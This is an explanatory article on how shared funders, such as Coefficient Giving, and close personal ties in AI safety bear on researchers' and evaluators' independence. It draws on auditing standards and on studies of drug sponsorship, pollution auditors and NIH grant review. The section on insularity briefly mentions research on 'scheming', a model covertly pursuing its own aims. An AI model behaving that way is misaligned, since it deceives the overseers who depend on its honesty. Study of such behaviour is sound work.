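# Shared funders and personal ties in AI safety, and what they mean for researchers' independence

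## How AI safety came to share funders, offices and friendships

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. People in the field develop methods for controlling AI systems, test new models for dangerous abilities and advise governments. For most of its history the field was tiny, and a few wealthy donors paid for it. Many of its members knew each other before they worked in it, and some now work at companies whose products others in the field inspect. Outsiders and many insiders therefore ask how independent the field's findings are.

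A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, a friendship or a possible job, could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator who tests a model built by her husband's employer has a conflict of interest even if her report is flawless. Independence in fact means that a researcher's ties do not influence her judgement, which nobody can observe directly. Independence in appearance means that she has no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt her judgement, which outsiders can check if people disclose their ties. Financial auditors have long used both ideas, because investors cannot redo an audit and have to decide whether to trust it. A researcher can have one kind of independence without the other. She may judge honestly while sharing an office with the people she assesses, or have no visible ties but slant her results because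 she hopes for a job offer.

### The donors

Much of the field's early money came through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with the money and time available. AFP, in an explainer that The Standard ran in October 2026, traced its roots to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. It took up AI largely through rationalism, a neighbouring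 online community whose central figure, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for some two decades that an AI far cleverer than people could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and a small group of private donors kept it going. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field's funding, date the increase in scale to 2015 and 2016. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, and Karnofsky began an AI programme at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grants to the field reached $330 million by 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

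Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient and Good Ventures are legally separate. Coefficient investigates and recommends grants, while Good Ventures provides most of the money and can decline a recommendation. By late 2024, Good Ventures was declining whole categories of grants. Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, rationalist organisations such as MIRI and the forum LessWrong, work on digital sentience, and outreach to high schools. He guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic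 money. He also estimated that they had to meet a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the grant round he had just helped to judge. Good Ventures has since agreed to consider some of this work again case by case, including right-of-centre AI policy.

That grant round belonged to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for years the main alternative source. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019, and part-time recommenders advise on its grants. In 2025 they recommended grants to 89 organisations, and 86% of the total went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes much smaller grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, often to individuals. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so it was not a fully separate donor.

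The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed that AI safety researchers who depend on one donor can lose their funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal effective altruist, financed the fund from the fortune he had made with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund opened in February 2022 and by August had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund shut down the same month. Some promised grants never arrived, and many organisations that had received money after 11 August had to return it through the bankruptcy process. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

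### How much money, and how much of it from one source

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is the nonprofit's primary funder and the author's former employer. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says the funder is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These sums cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, such as training programmes and events. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, which Coefficient supplied privately. Policy grants may explain the difference.

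The widest tally of funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which its author compiled over the summer from public grant lists, job adverts and staff posts. Its larger entries are these:

| Funder | Origin of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
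| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

Adding the smaller funds brings the totals to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share of these totals falls from roughly 72% to 56%, even though its giving more than doubles. The 2026 share is less certain, because the Longview forecast doubles the figure for the first half of the year and the OpenAI Foundation was only beginning to give. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be about 65%. The tally also omits private grants and counts some money twice where one fund gives to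 another.

The funding share for earlier years is also unclear. Todd put Good Ventures at more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding in December 2024, and 80,000 Hours says "well over 50%" through that year. But Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies an AI safety total of $450–750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be only 22–37%. The ratio is rough and the $168 million may leave out policy work, so a majority share remains plausible, but nobody has published accounts complete enough to confirm it.

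A single organisation can depend on one funder more heavily than the field as a whole does. Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures money often got 80% of their funding from it, which he considered extreme centralisation. In 2025, Coefficient itself described its share of the field as "concentrated" and said many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any one source.

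These totals exclude government and company money. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million of safety grants for 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. In late 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and OpenAI each announced $10 million in grants. Company spending on in-house safety teams is much harder to establish, and the researchers it pays for depend on an employer that sells AI rather than on a donor.

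80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, the field will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna and more on the financial success of the companies it evaluates.

### A small labour market

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the best recent headcount. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimate was 400. The count for each organisation is "an intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn and published output. Readers objected that the figures for Anthropic (40 technical staff) and Google DeepMind (30) looked too low, and one argued from the pattern of past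 revisions that the whole count might be 50–100% too low. It also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time. On these figures, the British, American and EU government bodies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have about 245 safety staff, a little over a fifth of the field.

In a field of that size, people often move between AI companies, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano led safety work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. His wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. When governments set up AI safety institutes, they needed hundreds of people with technical governance experience.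 Many came from nonprofits where philanthropic grants had paid for their training, according to 80,000 Hours.

Funders arrange many of the job moves in AI safety. Alex Lawsen, a senior programme officer at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that he had done a fair amount of headhunting for grantees, especially for board seats. Another grantmaker flew abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job for a safety organisation, and succeeded. Coefficient now runs Project Tailwind to find founders for new safety organisations, and says that many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. It has also reduced the number of approvals it requires, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about 30 of Coefficient's grantmaking staff focus on AI safety. A researcher who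 falls out with a few of them has few alternatives. This imbalance of power also affects what applicants tell grantmakers. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that applicants may flatter them, stretch the truth or treat a passing remark as a condition of funding.

AI safety became close-knit partly because of how it began. Campos and Schiff point out that the early funders had no degree courses, university programmes or record of success to judge applicants by, so they backed people without the usual signs of credibility and built training schemes and forums from scratch. People also relied partly on those they already knew. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than checking a stranger.

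Shared offices follow from the same conditions. The 67 active technical organisations in the 2025 headcount average nine people each, too few to sustain a seminar series or provide many informed colleagues. Constellation, which opened in Berkeley in 2021, gives people from different safety organisations a common workplace and runs the Astra Fellowship, some of whose projects involve grantmaking. The London Initiative for Safe AI is its counterpart in London. Coefficient supports coworking spaces as part of its fieldbuilding, so it may fund both a researcher and the office they work in. Sharing an office gives researchers quick criticism and early news of results, which matter in a field where a paper can be out of date before a conference accepts it. They also become friends with people whose work they may later have to judge.

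Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023. Campos and Schiff cite the closure as a case of an organisation that doubted whether its programme had done more good than harm, given the opportunities it had created to speed up AI development.

### The charge of insularity

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, studies the AI safety community through four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other, and that members then carry a shared outlook into companies, universities and policy bodies. As an interpretation of a culture, the paper can show how a consensus forms, but it does not test whether the consensus is wrong or whether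 a particular tie changed a particular result.

Critics have since pointed to effects on research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings) "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability skip mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. A 2025 paper on "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, raised a related concern that most papers reporting such behaviour came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed very powerful AI was near. The paper took the risk seriously and called for stricter standards of evidence.

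The way researchers publish makes this harder to correct. Much of the work first appears as preprints or on LessWrong, where discussion is fast and often detailed but many readers belong to the same circle. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the established machine-learning venues, and a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Peer review at those venues has problems too, since reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing.

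According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company, but its article offers no survey to support this sweeping claim. Its sources generally thought that people handled these situations in good faith, and the article notes that academics marry each other too. It alleges the appearance of conflicts of interest and a risk of groupthink, but documents no case in which a friendship or grant altered a finding. The article discloses that Coefficient, which it names among the ties it criticises, is Transformer's primary funder.

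## When a tie is evidence of bias and when it is only common

If nearly every safety researcher in the Bay Area has a close friend at an AI company, we learn almost nothing about a researcher's judgement from the fact that she has one. A tie is evidence of bias only to the extent that it is more common among biased researchers than among unbiased ones. A biased researcher here means one whose findings are pulled in one direction by something other than the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the share of biased researchers who have the tie by the share of unbiased researchers who have it. If the ratio is 1, the tie gives no information about bias, even if it looks bad.

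### A worked example

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are biased. The main funder has given grants to 90% of the biased researchers and 78% of the unbiased ones. A company has secretly paid 20% of the biased researchers and 2% of the unbiased ones.

| What an observer learns about a researcher | Biased (of 200) | Unbiased (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is biased |
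|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has a grant from the main funder | 180 | 624 | 1.15 | 22% |
| She has no grant from the main funder | 20 | 176 | 0.45 | 10% |
| She took a secret payment | 40 | 16 | 10 | 71% |

Before learning of either tie, the observer should put the chance that the researcher is biased at 20%. The grant raises it to 180 in 804, or about 22%, which is hardly a reason to think differently of her. The secret payment raises it to 40 in 56, or about 71%. That is strong evidence but not proof, since 16 of the 56 people who took the money are unbiased.

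The grant would be weak evidence of bias even if all 200 biased researchers had one. The ratio would be only 1.28 and the chance of bias 24%, because so many unbiased researchers have one too. A tie can also be rare without being evidence of bias. If 2% of the biased researchers and 2% of the unbiased ones had once worked for the same small firm, the ratio would be 1, and knowing that someone had worked there would not change the chance that they were biased.

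People will also disagree about the 20% starting point. A critic who believes that 80% of the field is biased would, after learning of the grant, put the chance that this researcher is biased at 82%. The critic and the field's defenders disagree about the field as a whole, and one researcher's grant cannot settle that.

Several weak ties can add up to stronger evidence of bias, but only if each is separate evidence. Three unrelated ties, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.15, would raise the chance of bias from 20% to 28%. In AI safety, one tie often leads to another. A grant may pay for a desk in a shared office, where the researcher makes friends. A critic who counts the grant, the office and the friends separately may be counting the same evidence three times.

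In real cases nobody knows these percentages, so judgments have to rely on experience with similar cases, including effects measured in other fields. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, judges the likelihood of influence by the value of the interest relative to normal income in the profession, how long and close the relationship is, and how much latitude the person has in making decisions. On this view, a seat on a company's scientific advisory board is more worrying than an occasional speaking fee.

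Critics of AI evaluators often point to ties that are common in the field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the same names recur on the boards of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, and that, with a few exceptions, the organisations share a background in effective altruism funding. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and the funder Longview Philanthropy. Careers like that are common among experienced people in the field, so they are weak evidence that any one evaluator judges badly. They are better evidence of how independent the twelve organisations' opinions are from one another.

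### A bias that the whole field shares

Suppose every researcher in a field has the same funder, and the funder's money leads them all to underrate the same risk. The tie then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Comparing researchers wouldn't reveal this bias, since they all make the same mistake. "Everyone here has that tie" is therefore a fair answer to a charge of bias against one researcher, but not to a charge against the whole field.

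Statisticians can put a figure on what a field loses when its members err together. Suppose n reviewers estimate the same quantity and their errors all have the same variance, v, a measure of spread. Any two reviewers' errors have a correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent reviewers it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n correlated ones are worth:

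m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent reviewers (10/5.5), and a hundred count as 1.98. As the group grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the ceiling here is two. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also finds this ceiling for equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". Lower correlations reduce the count much less: at 0.1, ten reviewers count as 5.3.

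The correlation in the formula is between errors, so agreement alone does not establish it. Ten reviewers may agree because the evidence is clear and all ten are right. The formula also describes the precision of an average, and a majority vote can do better, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out. For example, suppose eleven reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and they all repeat a single opinion in half of cases and judge separately in the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Their majority is right 70% of the time when they copy and 92% when they judge separately, or 81% overall. By the formula, these eleven are equivalent to 1.8 independent reviewers, but their majority is right more often than that of three independent reviewers, which would be right 78% of the time.

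A constant bias is harder to deal with than correlated error. Individual errors cancel out only if people's beliefs are independent and centred on the truth, according to *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013), a study of how groups form opinions. If ten thermometers all read two degrees too high, their average is also two degrees too high, and adding ten more of the same make does not correct it.

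Evidence of a shared bias has to come from outside the group. Someone can check the field's old forecasts against what happened, or give the same data to analysts with different funders and friends. But outsiders have their own interests and often know less about the systems they assess. If they disagree with the field, either side could be wrong, and later events may be the only way to find out which.

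### Five routes from a tie to bias

A tie can bias a researcher in several ways, and an investigator needs to know which one she suspects before she can look for evidence of it.

A funder can bias research through selection, by choosing researchers who already expect the answer it expects. Even if nobody pressures them and each reports her findings honestly, the published work as a whole leans towards the funder's view. Examining any single paper would not reveal this. Thompson notes that peer review is a better check on the results of particular projects than on the direction of research as a whole. Selection can be tested by comparing funded researchers with those whom the funder rejected or who had other donors. If the funded group's findings favour the funder's interest more often, selection is a likely cause. But a funder with good judgement would produce the same pattern by backing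 people who turn out to be right, so the comparison also needs some independent measure of who was right. Selection also affects topics. When Good Ventures declined whole categories of grants, it influenced which questions researchers had the money to study, whatever answers they might have reached.

A researcher who hopes to have a grant renewed, or to get a job at the company she is testing, has a reason to please. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants calls this a self-interest threat in its *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). A list of past payments can miss this threat because the money may not have arrived yet. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman faults AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for overlooking pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator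 whose sister's AI company offers to quadruple his salary while he is evaluating the company. An investigator would look for findings that became more favorable when the prospect of money or a job appeared, and for unfavorable results that were never published. Finding the unpublished results requires comparing a list of studies begun with a list of those published.

An AI company can punish an evaluator it has never paid by revoking the access she needs to test its models properly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier findings that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Their terms of service often prohibit such research outright. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for independent evaluation. The main sign of this kind of pressure is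 suppressed results, such as a report that comes out late or not at all, or a draft that loses its worst finding after the company reviews it. Investigators could also compare the results of evaluators whose access a company can revoke with those of others who tested the public version of the same model. An evaluator who fears losing access may also leave out a test that might cause trouble, and only a test plan written in advance would reveal the omission.

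Someone can go easy on a friend without gaining anything from it. IESBA calls this a familiarity threat, in which a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client's interests or too accepting of its work. An AI evaluator might similarly depart from her stated method, by allowing the company a second attempt that her protocol does not mention or by accepting a friend's assurance where she would normally ask for data. If she also conceals the friendship, the concealment is usually stronger evidence of bias than the friendship itself, since people who expect a tie to look harmless have less reason to hide it. Some people keep relationships quiet simply for privacy, though, so it matters whether she hid the tie from those who assigned her the work or only from the public. An evaluator may also be harsh on former colleagues to prove that she is not favouring them.

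Shared beliefs can bias a researcher who has no money at stake and no friends to protect, because she may read ambiguous results the way everyone around her does. IESBA lists groupthink and confirmation bias among the dangers to an accountant's judgement. A disclosure form will not catch these, because they involve no financial or personal interest to declare. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which deals with bodies that would verify AI systems, treats disclosure and recusal as workable remedies for financial conflicts but finds political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain. One sign of such bias is uneven scrutiny. A team that searches for software errors after every surprising result, but stops looking once a result matches its expectations, is departing from its method in one direction. Another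 sign is forecasts that repeatedly miss on the same side.

Several of these checks depend on a method that the researcher fixed and published beforehand. Thompson observes that the closer a study keeps to conventional methods, the less room it leaves for improper influence. RAND, a research institute, directly checked the method of *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper whose authors had disclosed conflicts. It gave the disclosures to reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop and scoring could systematically favour the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review can reveal a slanted method, but it is less suited to revealing beliefs that authors and reviewers share.

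### Why auditors must also appear independent

A member of the public who reads an evaluation report can apply almost none of these checks, because she does not see the drafts, the rejected grant applications or the tests the evaluator dropped. Several professions therefore restrict ties without waiting for evidence that a tie has done harm.

Dennis Thompson, of Harvard University, wrote about this problem in medicine in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993) and again in his 2009 paper. The later paper gives conflict-of-interest rules two purposes, to protect professional judgement and to sustain public confidence in it. Thompson also answers two common objections. When professionals protest that money would never sway them, he replies that outsiders cannot establish a person's motives, that seriously trying to would invade many people's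 privacy, and that decision-makers do not always know their own motives. When others ask the public to judge the work and ignore the worker's interests, he replies that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and that experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, adds that many research decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. Whether others accept such a decision may depend on whether they trust the person who made it.

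IESBA requires both kinds of independence from auditors. It judges independence in appearance by what an imagined "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude after weighing all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or could be expected to know. The third party need not be an accountant but must know enough to evaluate the accountant's conclusions impartially. An auditor lacks independence in appearance if the facts are so significant that the third party would probably conclude that her integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism had been compromised.

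The word "informed" matters because Thompson warns against rules that forbid "even the appearance" of a conflict. He argues that such loose rules allow accusations over circumstances that look suspicious only to people who don't know the facts. He also rejects the contrast between real and apparent conflicts, since "conflict of interest" refers only to a risk. The accountants still refer to appearances, but they meet much of his objection by using an informed observer as the standard. In AI safety, an informed observer would know how common a tie is and would not treat a grant from the field's largest funder like a secret payment.

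An appearance rule can still bar someone on evidence far too weak to show that she is biased. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that an accountant who has lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Removing her does not require showing that she judged anything wrongly. How strict the rule should be depends partly on how much harm a biased judgement would do, which Thompson weighs alongside the likelihood of influence. A 22% chance of bias may be tolerable in someone writing one paper among many, but it is much harder to accept in the only outsider who checks whether a dangerous model is ready for release.

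Strict rules can also exclude people whose expertise is needed. Thompson accepts that a scientist who holds the patent on a new treatment may have to help design its first trial, because nobody else knows enough to do it properly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI evaluators and concludes that excluding everyone with past connections to a leading developer would probably be impractical and undesirable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a narrower prohibition, under which lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit and other team members should disclose any they hold. An auditor can sell shares before the work begins but cannot undo a past job or an old friendship.

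## What studies in other fields measured about ties and judgement

Outsiders can rarely see whether a tie changed an AI evaluator's judgement. Researchers in medicine, pollution control and science funding have measured such changes because they can, for example, sort thousands of drug trials by sponsor or send a second inspector to sample the same factory chimney. Their results give a rough idea of how large the effects of ties can be.

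Most of the funders in these studies sold the product being judged and stood to profit from a favourable finding, whereas most AI safety donors do not sell AI. The results therefore apply more directly to an AI company that pays for a test of its own model than to a researcher with a grant from Coefficient Giving. A donor may still hope for a particular answer. Someone who gives millions because he thinks AI could kill everyone may expect to hear that a model is dangerous, while the company that built it would rather hear that it is safe. Funding from these two sources could therefore bias an evaluator in opposite directions.

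### Sponsors who sell the product

The evidence is most extensive for drug companies. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that compiles and grades medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh and four co-authors. It covers 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review pools these comparisons as risk ratios. Each ratio is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so 1 means no difference.

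| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

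If half of the other studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of the manufacturers' studies do. If sponsorship caused the whole difference, about one in five of the manufacturers' favourable results would have been unfavourable under another sponsor. The review rates the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is too wide to support any finding.

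The manufacturers' studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks for bias. Lundh and his co-authors found no difference in how the studies allocated patients to treatments, how completely they followed patients up or whether they reported outcomes selectively. The manufacturers' studies did better on blinding, which means not letting patients or researchers know who received which treatment. The review concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard tools for assessing bias do not explain.

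Cochrane authors have pointed out several ways for such a bias to get past those tools, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and puts "spin" on the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). A company might, for example, compare its drug with a placebo when an existing drug would be a harder test. The trial could otherwise be faultless. The ratio of 0.83 in the last row of the table suggests that spin plays some part, since manufacturers' conclusions matched their own results less often.

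Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, which weakens the comparison. A company may pay for large trials only of drugs that did well in small ones, so some of its extra successes may reflect good choices of drug. The review also covers only published results, so it leaves out any trial that a company chose not to publish.

An AI company that commissions an evaluation can similarly decide which version of the model the evaluator receives, how long she has to test it and which dangers she looks for. Publishing her test plan in advance will not help if the test is easy.

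### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plant chooses and pays the firm, and can hire another the following year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (roughly $200), well below the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

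Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Duflo and colleagues describe its four parts in detail in the working paper:

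- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
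- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

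The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. Neither the fall in air pollution nor the rise in the share of readings within the limit was large enough to distinguish from chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why only the worst polluters cleaned up. The estimated fall in average pollution depends on a few very dirty plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

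In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new system, so better auditors joining that system cannot explain the difference. A stricter test, which compares each reading with its back-check, gives a similar but less certain result. Of the five routes from a tie to bias, this evidence bears most directly on the hope of further work from the client, because auditors had less reason to please a plant that could not dismiss them.

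The experiment tested the four parts only together. Reported pollution jumped under the new system just when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor known for leniency would still win business even if someone checked her readings. A common pool to pay AI evaluators, which some reformers propose, would copy only one of the four parts.

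The back-check is harder to copy in AI. A second team can rerun a benchmark on the same version of a model if the company allows it, but nobody can measure whether the model is safe to release. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations with different specialities. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may suit work in which an auditor must first learn a client's business, as an evaluator inside an AI company would. Longer assignments would also give the evaluator more time to form friendships with the company's staff.

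The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and they warn that back-checkers and auditors might learn to collude over a longer period.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated the effects of reviewers' bias and knowledge at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score each grant application. She found that reviewers favoured projects in their own area but also understood them better than the rest of the committee did, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

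Li's 2013 draft begins with a simple model in which Q is the quality of an application and U is the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer from another area recommends the application if he expects Q to exceed U. A reviewer from the applicant's own area gains a personal benefit, B, when the project wins money, so he recommends the application if he expects Q to exceed U − B. His threshold is lower, but his estimate of Q is more precise.

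Bias and expertise therefore leave different patterns in the data. A biased reviewer raises the chances of every applicant in his area, strong or weak, while an expert reviewer raises the chances of strong applicants and lowers those of weak ones, because he can tell them apart. In the model, if B is too large, the committee learns nothing from the recommendation and rejects the application.

To test this, Li assembled almost 100,000 applications and the names of the reviewers at each meeting. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured quality by later publications and citations, even for applications that the NIH had turned down. She could do this because applicants for large grants have often nearly finished the research and publish it even without the grant. Li matched the titles of applications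 to the applicants' later papers and counted only papers published too soon for the grant money to have affected them.

Better scientists receive more citations, so closeness and quality tend to go together. To separate the two, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members. Some members were permanent, with four-year terms and more influence, and others were temporary. If permanent and temporary members cite equally good applicants, any advantage from being cited by more permanent members comes from those members' influence.

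Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised her chance of a grant by 3.1%, the same effect as improving the quality of her application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at telling strong applicants from weak ones when at least one permanent member knew the applicants' area. The correlation Li uses to measure this was more than 50% higher for those applicants.

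The draft estimates that the quality of the research the committees funded would have fallen by 2–3% if they had treated applicants close to their members like strangers. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at around 3%. By these estimates, letting tied reviewers take part brought a small net gain, but this does not show that every such reviewer did more good than harm.

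Results from other fields are mixed on whether reviewers favour research like their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews in which reviewers were harsher on applicants whose work was closer to theirs. But Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* summarises a study of more than 40,000 abstracts in which academic selection committees favoured candidates with research like their own, regardless of the quality of their publications. Knowing a field well may make a reviewer stricter or more generous, perhaps depending on whether she sees the applicant as a rival or an ally.

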